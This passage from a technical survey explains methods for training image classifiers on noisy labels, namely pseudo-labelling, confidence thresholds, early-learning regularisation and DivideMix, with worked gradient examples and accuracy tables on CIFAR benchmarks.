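| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

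With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labelling may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained on only the 500 labelled images had a test error of 43.64%, although it also benefited from stronger regularisation.

Mixup draws a random number δ between 0 and 1 and trains on the blended image δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ with the blended target δt₁ + (1 − δ)t₂. If an image with the mistaken pseudo-label "cat" makes up 60% of a blend with a truck, the target for cat is only 0.6. Blended targets rarely train the network towards certainty, so its next pseudo-labels are softer. The mislabelled image is also blended differently each time, which makes the error harder to memorise. *On Mixup Training* (2019) links the blended targets to better calibration, a closer match between the network's confidence and its accuracy.

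Arazo and colleagues produced the pseudo-labels by running the original, unblended images through the network separately. Mixup also lowered their measure of self-confirmation. Some of that drop is automatic, because mixup makes a network less certain of correct predictions too, so the lower error rates are better evidence that mixup helps.

Requiring a minimum number of labelled images in each batch changes the balance of the loss. With 500 labels among 45,000 training images, a batch of 100 contains about one labelled image, and the other 99 train the network to repeat its own predictions. Requiring 16 gives the trusted labels a steady influence on the loss. With 4,000 labels, an average batch already contains about nine, which would explain why the extra gain on CIFAR-10 was so small. Requiring 64 was too many, and the error with 500 labels rose to 19.40%.

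The trusted labels matter most at the start. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) ran a later semi-supervised method on a simple two-class problem and tracked the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. The final accuracy was almost the same with 5, 10 or 20 labelled points per class, but much lower with two. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the method corrected few of its remaining errors. Adding better pseudo-labels for a short period also helped more early in training.

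Even together, the two remedies were not fully reliable. When Arazo and colleagues switched to a 28-layer network with fewer weights, the error with 500 labels was 29.50%. The network failed to learn some of the labelled images while fitting wrong pseudo-labels. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced the error to 14.14% at one setting, but at a stronger setting the error was 30.56%.

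### Confidence thresholds

Most later methods keep doubtful pseudo-labels out of training. The standard example is FixMatch (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020). The network first classifies a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, for instance a flipped or shifted one. If the top probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes a hard pseudo-label, and the network is trained to predict that class from a heavily distorted copy of the same image. If the top probability is lower, the image adds nothing to the loss at that step.

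Few predictions pass the threshold early in training and more pass as the network improves, so the method needs no fixed starting epoch. With 250 labelled images, FixMatch had an error of 5.07% on CIFAR-10. Thresholds well below 0.95 reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, so Sohn and colleagues concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number.

The threshold alone isn't enough. With a slight distortion in place of the heavy one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. If the network already gives an image a probability of 0.97, training on the same view has a gradient of only 0.03 and merely confirms the prediction. On a distorted view the probability might be 0.5, and the network learns to recognise the object from less evidence.

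*CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) describes confidence-based selection as the dominant family of semi-supervised methods. Its main weakness, according to the paper, is that confident mistakes pass the threshold and training then reinforces them. *When Confidence Fails* (Liu and Liu, 2025) found that when a network labels individual pixels in an image, correct and incorrect predictions overlap so heavily at high confidence that no single cut-off can separate them. Joint optimisation had the same problem at 70% noise, where a threshold of 0.95 would have admitted those 2,000 or so wrong labels, nearly 6% of all the labels above it.

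A threshold of 0.95 therefore doesn't guarantee that 95% of the accepted labels are right. *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a limit on the error rate, usually 5%. The method trains a separate confidence score on held-out labelled images, then finds the lowest threshold on that score that keeps errors within the limit. Added to FixMatch, it raised accuracy from 59.09% to 69.10% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.8% to 92.69% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it by about one point on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

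The improvement relies on extra labels. For CIFAR-100, the method used 6,000 held-out labelled images to set its scores and thresholds, more than twice the 2,500 labelled images used to train the classifier. FixMatch used those 6,000 images only to choose between versions of the model.

FixMatch normally discards an image's pseudo-label as soon as the network's confidence drops. In the same experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues made FixMatch keep these old pseudo-labels, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 90% to 67.62%. Keeping old pseudo-labels made almost no difference when they used the more accurate ones from their own method.

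They also varied the error limit during training. Tightening it from 40% to 1% gave 91.11% on CIFAR-10, while loosening it from 1% to 40% gave 35.38%, with very large differences between runs. Early errors were evidently not permanent here, unlike in Wen and colleagues' two-class problem. This may be because there were 25 trusted labels per class here and two in theirs.

Thresholds also discard useful examples. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a FixMatch network halfway through training on CIFAR-100. For each image, they divided its distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the centre of the nearest other class, so a ratio of 1 marks the approximate boundary. The ratio averaged 0.565 for accepted images and 1.006 for rejected ones. The network was therefore getting little training on images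 near the boundary, which would help it learn to separate the classes.

Accepting more images didn't solve the problem. In a related method, FlexMatch, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy on images near a boundary from 33.28% to only 34.15%. Putting some of the rejected images back into training with their original pseudo-labels increased the overall error in all three methods tested.

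Jiang and colleagues instead trained a small second network to propose a corrected soft label for each rejected image. Their procedure tries out a training step on the proposals and checks whether the classifier improves on labelled and high-confidence images. Accuracy near the boundary rose to 46.08%, a gain of 12.80 points. Overall error fell in all 30 comparisons, by 1.49 points on average. The check still relies partly on confident pseudo-labels, so confident mistakes can distort its result. In one failure, the procedure moved the true class of a blurry flower from second place to fortieth, and the classifier ended up predicting "poppy" for what was probably a tulip.

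Class overlap is a problem for any threshold. For the earlier blurred photograph, whose correct target is cat 0.8 and dog 0.2, a well-calibrated network will predict 0.8 for cat, and a threshold of 0.95 will exclude the image throughout training. An overconfident network may predict 0.96, and the image then enters training with the incorrect target of cat 1.0.

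## Holding the model to its earlier predictions: early-learning regularisation (2020)

Bootstrapping and joint optimisation rewrite the label the network trains on. Early-learning regularisation (ELR), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the given label in the loss and adds a term that pulls the network towards its own earlier predictions. If the network made those predictions before it started memorising wrong labels, this term should counteract the effect of those labels.

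### The target and the penalty

ELR keeps a target t for every training image and updates it once per epoch, when the image comes up:

t(k) ← μ t(k) + (1 − μ) p(k)

This is a running average that gives older predictions less weight. The constant μ, the momentum, is 0.7 or 0.9 in the published settings. About half of the average comes from the last two predictions at 0.7, and from the last seven at 0.9. Every target starts at zero, so with μ = 0.7 its entries add up to only 0.3 after the first epoch and 0.92 after the seventh. The pull toward the target is therefore weak while the predictions are still poor.

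The loss for one image is

L = −Σ y(k) log p(k) + λ log(1 − s), where s = Σ p(k) t(k)

Here y is the given label, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and s is the inner product of the prediction and the target. This product is close to 1 only when both put nearly all their probability on the same class. As s rises, log(1 − s) falls, so training favours predictions that agree with the target.

To find the gradient, note that raising the logit z(c) raises p(c) and lowers every other probability in proportion to its size. The inner product then changes at the rate p(c) [t(c) − s], and the chain rule gives the full gradient:

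p(c) − y(c) + λ g(c), where g(c) = p(c) [s − t(c)] / (1 − s)

Since s is an average of the target's entries, weighted by the prediction, g is negative for the class with the largest entry in the target. Gradient descent therefore raises that class's logit, whatever the label.

For the photograph labelled dog, the network predicts cat with probability 0.7. If the target for cat is 0.9, the ordinary gradient on the cat logit is still +0.7, which lowers the logit. The inner product is 0.66 and g is −0.49, so with λ = 3 the total gradient is −0.78, which raises the cat logit despite the label.

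The penalty also acts on correctly labelled images. If the network gives the class "cat" a probability of 0.99 on a correctly labelled cat image, the ordinary gradient has shrunk to −0.01 and by itself barely changes the weights. With a target of 0.97, the penalty contributes −0.71, about seventy times as much. The contribution is this large because of the logarithm. Without it, a penalty of −λs would contribute only −0.03 and would fade along with the ordinary gradient.

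Liu and colleagues tracked the gradients of both terms on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. After early learning, the penalty supplied most of the gradient on correctly labelled images and cancelled the cross-entropy gradient on mislabelled ones.

### Why a cross-entropy term fails

A more obvious choice would be to add −λ Σ t(k) log p(k), the cross-entropy between the target and the prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence used in joint optimisation has the same gradient. The total is then

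p(k) − y(k) + λ [p(k) − t(k)]

This is bootstrapping again, with the blended target (y + λt) / (1 + λ). Suppose a photograph is labelled dog, the running average gives cat a probability of 0.7, λ is 3, and the network can fit the photograph individually. The blended target for cat is 0.53. As the prediction falls towards it, the running average follows, and the target falls to 0.39, then 0.30, and eventually to zero, so the network still memorises the dog label, but more slowly.

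The term also works against correct labels. The target is a running average, so it lags behind a rising prediction. If the prediction for the right class is 0.99 and the target is 0.97, the term pushes the prediction down. Liu and colleagues tried this version with several values of λ. With a small λ, the network memorised wrong labels as usual. With a larger λ, it first overfitted its early estimates, right or wrong, and then memorised the labels anyway. ELR avoids this because its penalty pulls predictions towards the target's leading class rather than its exact probabilities.

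### The early-learning theorem

ELR assumes that early predictions are worth keeping, and Liu and colleagues proved this in a simple setting. The data points form two clusters centred at v and −v, where v is a unit vector, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. With probability Δ, a fair coin flip replaces a point's label, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

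The theorem assumes that σ is below a limit that depends on Δ, and that the ratio of dimensions to examples lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1 as both grow without bound. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, this means 80 to 100 dimensions for every 100 examples.

Under these conditions, with probability approaching 1, the weights first move towards v, the direction that separates the true classes. Accuracy on the mislabelled training examples rises from about 50% to over 99.99%. Meanwhile, the gap between prediction and label shrinks for correctly labelled examples and grows for mislabelled ones. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label.

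At the start, the gap between prediction and label is about the same size for every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction the classifier learns. Once it has learned that direction, the correctly labelled examples contribute less to the gradient and the wrongly labelled ones contribute more. The data has so many dimensions that the classifier can fit each wrong label separately, using directions at right angles to v.

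The proof assumes that label errors are unrelated to the input and therefore average out, but instance-dependent noise may not average out. The theorem also does not cover the penalty itself, and Liu and colleagues left the penalty's behaviour during training as an open problem.

### Accuracy and ablations

The table gives test accuracies for a 34-layer network, averaged over five draws of the noise.

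| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Bootstrapping | ELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 81.88% | 82.23% | 89.15% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 53.82% | 54.12% | 73.86% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 80.11% | 81.21% | 90.12% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 48.20% | 47.66% | 68.28% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 18.10% | 21.64% | 29.78% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 42.74% | 45.12% | 73.26% |

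ELR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only slightly as asymmetric noise increased, from 74.20% with 10% noise to 73.26% with 40%. Liu and colleagues set λ to 3 for symmetric noise and 1 for asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, and to 7 on CIFAR-100. Someone with a real dataset may not know which kind of noise it has, and so may not know which λ to use, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed little across the values they tried.

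The running average matters far more. Using the current prediction as the target instead reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise from about 86% to 38%, probably because the penalty then acts at full strength from the first batch, when the network has learned almost nothing. The average is not enough by itself, because without the penalty the targets eventually came to reflect the wrong labels too.

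A stronger version, ELR+, adds mixup, a second network and weight averaging. Each network gets its targets from a copy of the other network whose weights are a running average over training. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, the basic method scored 72.54%. Adding only the second network raised that to 73.49%, only weight averaging to 76.50% and only mixup to 81.43%, while adding all three gave 88.62%. The second network helped least by itself, although exchanging targets might be expected to interrupt self-confirmation, since two networks need not make the same mistakes. On Clothing1M, ELR scored 72.87% and ELR+ 74.81%, against 69.10% for ordinary training.

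### When the early prediction is wrong

Nothing in the penalty depends on whether the early prediction was right. Suppose there are two classes and the running average has caught up with the prediction, so that t equals p. For the cat logit, g then simplifies to −[p(cat) − 0.5]. If a group of similar photographs must all receive the same prediction, and a share q of them have the label cat, the average gradient is

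p(cat) − q − λ [p(cat) − 0.5]

For λ above 1, this is zero at p(cat) = (λ/2 − q) / (λ − 1). The network moves towards certainty that the photographs show cats when p(cat) is above that tipping point, and towards certainty that they show dogs when it is below.

With λ = 3 and a single photograph labelled dog, q is 0 and the tipping point is 0.75, so a network that gives cat a probability of 0.8 will keep predicting cat. ELR has then resisted a wrong label if the photograph shows a cat, but preserved a mistake if it shows a dog. For a hundred photographs of cats, eighty of them labelled cat, the tipping point is 0.35. A network that starts by giving cat 0.3 therefore settles on dog despite the eighty correct labels. With λ = 7, the same would happen from any starting probability below 0.45.

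Setting λ to 1 removes this trap, because the gradient becomes 0.5 − q and only the majority of the labels counts. But a network that can fit individual photographs will then eventually memorise their labels. Choosing β in bootstrapping posed the same dilemma.

ELR distorts predictions on ambiguous images more than bootstrapping does. If the hundred photographs are too blurry to tell apart, the correct prediction for cat is 0.8. Hard bootstrapping with β = 0.8 moves this prediction to 0.84, whereas ELR, starting from 0.8, pushes it towards 1 at every published value of λ.

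Because the targets start at zero, the regulariser has little effect at first and the model learns mainly from the labels. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues also gradually raised the regulariser's weight λ, from under 1% of its final value to about 29% after 20,000 training steps.

*Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2023) suggests that such precautions can fail. It compares ELR with Robust Data Ambiguation, the paper's own method, which adds candidate labels to doubtful examples. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, ELR averaged 48.72% over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 26.93 points. In the original ELR experiments, the deviation was 0.31 points at 40% noise and 0.67 at 60%. Four runs near 61% and one near 1%, the level of random guessing, would produce roughly the average and deviation in the 2023 paper. Lienen and Hüllermeier do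 not explain the result or list the individual runs. It is plausible that ELR held a network to poor early predictions, especially as λ is largest for CIFAR-100, but their experiment does not establish this.

But in the same comparison, ELR was the most accurate method on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, at 74.19% with a deviation of 0.23. It also came first on every set of human labels. It scored 62.80% on CIFAR-100N and 84.82% on CIFAR-10N Worst, where ordinary training reached 64.93%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, however, it scored 82.18%, about eight points below its original result and behind Robust Data Ambiguation's 85.95%.

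### Self-adaptive training and SOP

*Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) also used a running average, but let it replace the label. Each target starts as the given label and stays fixed for 60 epochs. The method then updates it every epoch to 0.9 times the old target plus 0.1 times the prediction. If the network keeps predicting cat with near certainty for a photograph labelled dog, cat overtakes dog after seven updates, and after 22 dog's share of the target is below a tenth. The method also weights each image by the largest entry in its target, so an image whose target is split evenly between two classes counts half as much as one whose target is entirely one class.

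Self-adaptive training reached 92.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and 78.58% with 80%. ELR, with a similar type of learning-rate schedule, scored 91.43% and 80.69%. Huang and colleagues found that self-adaptive training could do worse than ordinary training in networks about a tenth the size of a standard 18-layer network, because the small networks' predictions are too poor to serve as labels. In larger networks, a consistent mistake can still become permanent once the original label has little weight in the training target, as can happen in joint optimisation.

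*Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduces sparse over-parameterisation (SOP), which gives every image its own adjustable noise term. Training makes the prediction plus the noise term match the given label. If the network predicts 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog for the photograph labelled dog, a noise term of −0.7 for cat and +0.7 for dog makes the sum match the label exactly, leaving no error for training to correct.

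The noise terms could in principle fit every label, so SOP builds them from squared quantities that start very close to zero. The derivative of u² is 2u, so a tiny u grows slowly and becomes large only if the mismatch persists. This gives the network time to fit the correct labels first. Liu, Zhu and colleagues proved that this procedure can separate the errors exactly for a linear model with suitably simple data and few wrong labels. In deep networks it still depends on early learning, because the early model determines the noise terms, as *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise* (2024) describes. If the network fails to fit a correct label for long enough, SOP could treat that label as noise.

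In its own paper, SOP beat ELR by 0.6 to 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 with 20% to 60% symmetric noise, but lost by 5.5 points at 80%. In Lienen and Hüllermeier's comparison, SOP's results varied far less than ELR's on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, at 64.28% with a deviation of 1.44. SOP trailed ELR in every test on human labels.

### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

ELR+ now ranks low among methods that combine several techniques. In *XMix*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on human labels. ELR+ scored 91.1% on CIFAR-10N Worst, the lowest of nine methods, and 66.7% on CIFAR-100N, the second lowest of eight. Their own method, XMix, scored 96.4% and 74.2%. It uses features from a separately pretrained network, but ProMix, the older method it builds on, scored 96.3% and 73.8% without them.

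That ranking comes from the designers of a competing method. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) mainly compares its method with other modified losses, and lists ELR+ among several techniques that can be combined with such losses. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that covers ten methods but not ELR.

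The penalty is still used as a component of other methods. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) applies it class by class to aerial and satellite images that can have several labels, and combines it with label correction. Many of the methods that outrank ELR+, including ProMix, instead try to identify the wrong labels and train on the rest.

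## Sorting examples by loss and correcting the suspect ones: DivideMix (2020)

A wrong label does no harm if training leaves it out. Most methods find wrong labels using the loss on the given label. Because of early learning, an image whose loss is still high after a few epochs is more likely to be mislabelled. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) sorts the training set this way before every epoch, discards the labels that look wrong and treats those images as unlabelled. It trains two networks, and each sorts the examples for the other to guard against self-confirmation.

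### Dynamic bootstrapping and SELFIE

Arazo and colleagues had already used the loss to give each image its own weight in bootstrapping. After every epoch, their method, dynamic bootstrapping, fits a mixture of two distributions, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, to the losses of all training images. Both are beta distributions, which run from 0 to 1 and can be skewed. Bayes' rule then gives the probability v that a label is wrong, and the target becomes (1 − v) y(k) + v h(k), where y is the given label and h is the hard pseudo-label.

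With 80% of CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, final accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 25.7% for a fixed weight and 27.8% for a version with soft pseudo-labels. As in soft bootstrapping, a soft target that the software treats as a constant does not stop the prediction from drifting towards the given label. As the prediction drifts, the loss falls, which lowers v and speeds up the drift. A hard pseudo-label counteracts the given label as long as another class has the highest predicted probability.

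Adding mixup and the class-prior term from joint optimisation raised accuracy to 86.6% at the 80% noise rate. At 90%, the same combination ended at 9.9%, no better than guessing. Arazo and colleagues raised this to 68.7% by giving suspect images less weight in the blends and moving gradually from soft to hard pseudo-labels. On Clothing1M, their method reached just over 71%, slightly below joint optimisation. They found that a pretrained network fitted the wrong labels in that dataset within one epoch, which left little difference in loss between correctly and wrongly labelled images.

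Song, Kim and Lee (2019), in *SELFIE*, were more cautious and relabelled only images that the network could correct "with high precision", which they judged by whether its recent predictions for an image agreed. They chose the last 15 predictions and an uncertainty limit of 0.05. If one of the 15 differs, the entropy is 0.24, or 0.11 on a scale where ten equally common classes score 1, so on CIFAR-10 all 15 have to agree. More images become usable as the network improves, but an image also passes the test if the network makes the same mistake on it 15 times.

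### Sorting the images

DivideMix starts with a warm-up in which both networks train normally on all the given labels. The warm-up lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, 30 on CIFAR-100 and one on Clothing1M, and has to end before the networks memorise many wrong labels. Asymmetric noise makes this harder because a network soon learns a regular confusion, such as deer labelled as horses, and most losses drop to nearly zero. For this kind of noise, Li and colleagues subtract the entropy of the prediction from the warm-up loss. This is the entropy term from soft bootstrapping with its sign reversed, so it discourages confident predictions and keeps the losses spread out.

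Before each later epoch, the method fits two Gaussian curves to a network's losses on the whole training set. An image's clean probability, w, is the posterior probability that its loss belongs to the curve with the lower mean. Suppose that curve has a mean of 0.2 and covers 60% of the images, the other has a mean of 2.2 and covers 40%, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a network predicts cat 0.7 and dog 0.3 for a photograph labelled dog, its loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.2. This is about midway between the two means, where the curves are equally high before they are scaled by their shares of the images, so w is about 0.6, the share of the curve with the lower mean.

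Images with w of at least 0.5 (0.6 at the 90% noise rate) keep their labels and form the labelled set. The others lose their labels and form the unlabelled set. The score measures only how well the network fits the label, so an unusual cat with the correct label may get a low w, and a wrong label that is easy to learn may get a high one.

The best distribution to fit to the losses seems to depend on the type of noise. On CIFAR-10 with 80% random labels, Arazo and colleagues found that beta distributions separated correct from wrong labels better than Gaussians. Li and colleagues found that beta distributions became too flat and failed on asymmetric noise.

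A network that sorted its own training data could confirm its own errors. If a wrong label entered the labelled set, the network would train on it, the loss on that example would fall, and the label would look even cleaner at the next sorting. DivideMix therefore uses two networks, A and B, and each network's losses decide which labels the other trains on. An error can still confirm itself, but only by passing through both networks. If A's losses admit a wrong label to B's labelled set and B learns it, B's losses will admit the same label to A's set at the next sorting.

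### Refining and guessing the targets

The two networks train in turn, each with the other held fixed. For an image in the labelled set, the network averages its predictions, p, over two randomly altered copies and mixes them with the given label:

t(k) = w y(k) + (1 − w) p(k)

This is bootstrapping with β set to w for each image. If the average prediction for the photograph is cat 0.7 and dog 0.3, the refined probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 for dog and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for cat. The method then sharpens this label by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. Li and colleagues set T to 0.5, which squares the probabilities. The squares are 0.518 and 0.078, so the final target is dog 0.87 and cat 0.13.

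Since w is at least 0.5 in the labelled set, the given label always keeps at least half of the target's weight. Refinement can therefore reduce the weight of a wrong label in this set, but it can't make another class outweigh it.

If w had been 0.49, DivideMix would have discarded the photograph's label and set its target from the average prediction of both networks, a step Li and colleagues call co-guessing. If both networks predict cat with probability 0.7, sharpening gives a target of cat 0.84 and dog 0.16. With w at 0.5, the target would have been dog 0.78, so a tiny change in the loss can switch the target from dog to cat. Sharpening 0.7 to 0.84 also counts one prediction twice, as in the earlier example.

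Mixup then blends every image with another drawn from either set, with the first image making up at least half of the blend. The loss is cross-entropy if the first image is labelled, and the squared difference between target and prediction if it is unlabelled. The squared difference limits how much a confident wrong guess can add to the loss. The loss also includes the class-prior term from joint optimisation.

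A weight on the squared loss controls how much the guessed labels matter. Li and colleagues chose it with a small validation set and used values up to 150. They set it to zero for Clothing1M and for CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric or 40% asymmetric noise. With the weight at zero, a guessed label enters a target only as the smaller part of a blend with a labelled image, so DivideMix is closer to training on selected labels with strong mixup than to replacing wrong labels.

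### Accuracy

The table gives test accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs, as reported by Li and colleagues. The symmetric noise rates are the shares of labels replaced at random. The dynamic bootstrapping results include mixup. Each of the last two columns shows DivideMix with a different use of the second network removed.

| Dataset and noise | Dynamic bootstrapping | DivideMix | Trained as a pair, one network tested | Single network throughout |
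|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 86.6% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 86.3% | 92.1% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 47.6% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | 20.5% | 31.0% | 29.2% | 27.2% |

On Clothing1M, DivideMix scored 74.76%, about the same as ELR+. Label refinement mattered most for asymmetric noise, where removing it lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 86.3%. With 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. This fits the weakness of loss-based sorting, since regular confusions are easier to learn than random errors, so more of the regular ones will be mistaken for clean labels.

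### Two networks trained on the same labels

DivideMix normally averages the predictions of both networks at test time, which improves accuracy even if the networks exchange nothing during training. The fourth column of the table gives results without this averaging, so its lead over the last column measures the benefit of training the networks as a pair. The lead is only 0.2 points in the easier CIFAR-10 settings but 2.0 points on CIFAR-100 at the 90% noise rate. Training as a pair helps, but about half or more of the total benefit of a second network comes from averaging at test time.

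Earlier work on co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss images for each other, suggests why the exchange does not help more. According to *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019), the networks filter out different errors at first because they start from different random weights, but they gradually converge until the pair behaves like one network selecting its own training images. The paper's remedy is to train only on images the two networks classify differently.

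*Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022) also found that the networks grew more alike during training. It traces the idea to co-training, an older method that relies on distinct views of the data. Noisy image datasets usually lack such views, so *Asymmetric Co-teaching with Multi-view Consensus for Noisy Label Learning* (2023) creates differences between the two networks by training them in different ways.

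Training two networks together can still help when they are only partly independent. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) flipped 45% of CIFAR-10 labels to an adjacent class and found that wrong labels had less influence on the gradient when two networks exchanged images than when one network chose its own. But *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation* (2020) warns that if both networks share a bias, the exchange may reinforce it, for example when both have low losses on the most common class and therefore keep selecting it.

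The two networks in DivideMix differ in their starting weights, the order of their training batches, their division of the data and their targets. These differences can expose accidental errors made by one network, but are much less likely to expose errors that both networks learn from the labels. If people often label a certain kind of cat as a dog, both networks train on the same misleading examples, so their agreement adds little evidence that the label is correct.

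### Wrong corrections under heavy noise

In *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found a different weakness in DivideMix. They replaced 90% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and, in every epoch, compared each prediction with the given label and the true label. Few predictions repeated a wrong given label, so DivideMix was avoiding memorisation. But throughout training, many predictions matched neither label. The network had replaced one wrong label with another, and the new errors then became training targets.

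Chen and colleagues plotted these shares but gave no percentages. DivideMix's test accuracy was 75.4%, so the networks misclassified about a quarter of new images, which suggests the scale of the problem.

Their remedy, Robust Label Refurbishment (Robust LR), keeps every given label and does not divide the data. Each target is w y(k) + (1 − w) q(k), where q is the sharpened average prediction of the two networks and w comes from the other network's losses. For the photograph labelled dog, with w = 0.49 and no sharpening, the target is dog 0.64 and cat 0.36. DivideMix would have discarded the label at that value of w. Chen and colleagues argue that even a wrong label can carry information, since an aeroplane labelled as a bird, for example, probably looks somewhat like one.

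Robust LR also treats images differently at each step. It computes losses and pseudo-labels on lightly altered images but trains on heavily distorted ones, much as FixMatch does. The final accuracies show a large gain at high noise:

| Dataset and noise | DivideMix | Robust LR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 92.1% | 93.7% |
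| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | 31.0% | 37.3% |

Most of Robust LR's gain at the 90% noise rate probably comes from the heavy distortions. AugDesc, a version of DivideMix that adds them, scored 89.4% on CIFAR-10 and 36.7% on CIFAR-100. That leaves 3.4 and 0.6 points to attribute to the other parts of Robust LR.

The other parts help keep training stable. At the 90% noise rate on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues replaced the mixture of label and prediction with a choice of one or the other, using a threshold of w = 0.5. Accuracy peaked at 73.8% but ended at 23.9%. In some rounds the Gaussian fit failed, marking more than 95% of the images as probably clean. They noted that further tuning could stabilise this version. At noise rates up to 80%, the same change made almost no difference.

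Final accuracy was 31.1% when every image had a fixed weight of 0.5 instead of w, which amounts to bootstrapping with β = 0.5. When Robust LR used one network instead of two, its accuracy fell by 12.9 points to 79.9%. At the 20%, 50% and 80% noise rates, the drop was between 0.8 and 1.3 points. A second network therefore helps most when random errors are very common, which is also when the two networks are most likely to make different mistakes.

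The sorting seemed to work well on this noise. At noise rates of 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, Robust LR rated 18%, 44%, 70% and 78% of the labels as probably wrong, while the true shares were about 18%, 45%, 72% and 81%. These similar totals do not prove that it picked the right images, but they suggest that finding the correct replacement labels was harder than identifying the wrong ones.

Robust LR also did well on ANIMAL-10N, which Song and colleagues released with SELFIE. The dataset has 50,000 training images of easily confused animals, and about 8% of its labels are human mistakes. Robust LR scored 88.5% and SELFIE 81.8%, though the two results come from different papers and training set-ups.

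### Confidence in a correction

Albert, Arazo and colleagues (2023), in *Is your noise correction noisy?*, proposed a second round of sorting to detect wrong replacement labels before training on them. Their method uses one network and first finds suspect labels by their loss. It then averages the predictions for two slightly altered copies of each suspect image and sharpens the result into a pseudo-label. The pseudo-loss is the cross-entropy between this pseudo-label and the prediction for the unaltered image. A second Gaussian mixture turns the pseudo-loss into a weight, so doubtful corrections count for less in training.

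On CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise, the weight raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.2 points, depending on what else the training included. It helped most, by 2.1 points, in a test where 40% of the images came from outside the dataset's classes. No available label is right for these images, so a method can do no better than ignore the guess.

The pseudo-loss still measures only whether the network's predictions are consistent with each other. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for all three versions of a dog photograph, the pseudo-loss is low. Albert and colleagues found that the pseudo-loss identified correct pseudo-labels about as well as ordinary confidence or entropy did. All three measures became less reliable late in training, as the network's confidence in its wrong predictions increased.

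### Human errors on CIFAR-100N

Human mistakes cause a problem at an earlier step, because sorting by loss misses many of them. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (August 2026), Fan and Li studied the human labels of CIFAR-100N. They scored each label by its loss and used the sharpened average prediction of two networks as the pseudo-target.

Among wrongly labelled images with a high clean score, the pseudo-target repeated the wrong label 99.7% of the time. Among all images with a high clean score, including correctly labelled ones, it was right on 74.7% and wrong with high confidence on 19.2%, which is about three quarters of its mistakes.

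A label gets a high score because the networks already predict it, and the same networks supply the pseudo-target, so the label and pseudo-target will nearly always match. This makes the 99.7% less surprising. The more important result is that roughly a quarter of the labels that passed as clean were wrong.

Fan and Li's counts show how this limits correction. Of 20,100 wrong labels, 9,993 received a low clean score, and 60.4% of the pseudo-targets for these were right. The other 10,107 did not receive a low score. By subtraction, the pseudo-target was right for only about 180 of them (2%) and repeated the wrong label for the other 98%. These counts come from training with Fan and Li's improved method, described below, so the improvement did not solve the problem.

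Some of the "wrong" labels are defensible, as with the man holding a flatfish, so a network that repeats one has not necessarily made a mistake. Even so, the result is the reverse of Chen and colleagues' finding. With heavy random noise, DivideMix seldom accepted a wrong label but often replaced it with another wrong one, whereas with human noise, half of the wrong labels were never selected for correction.

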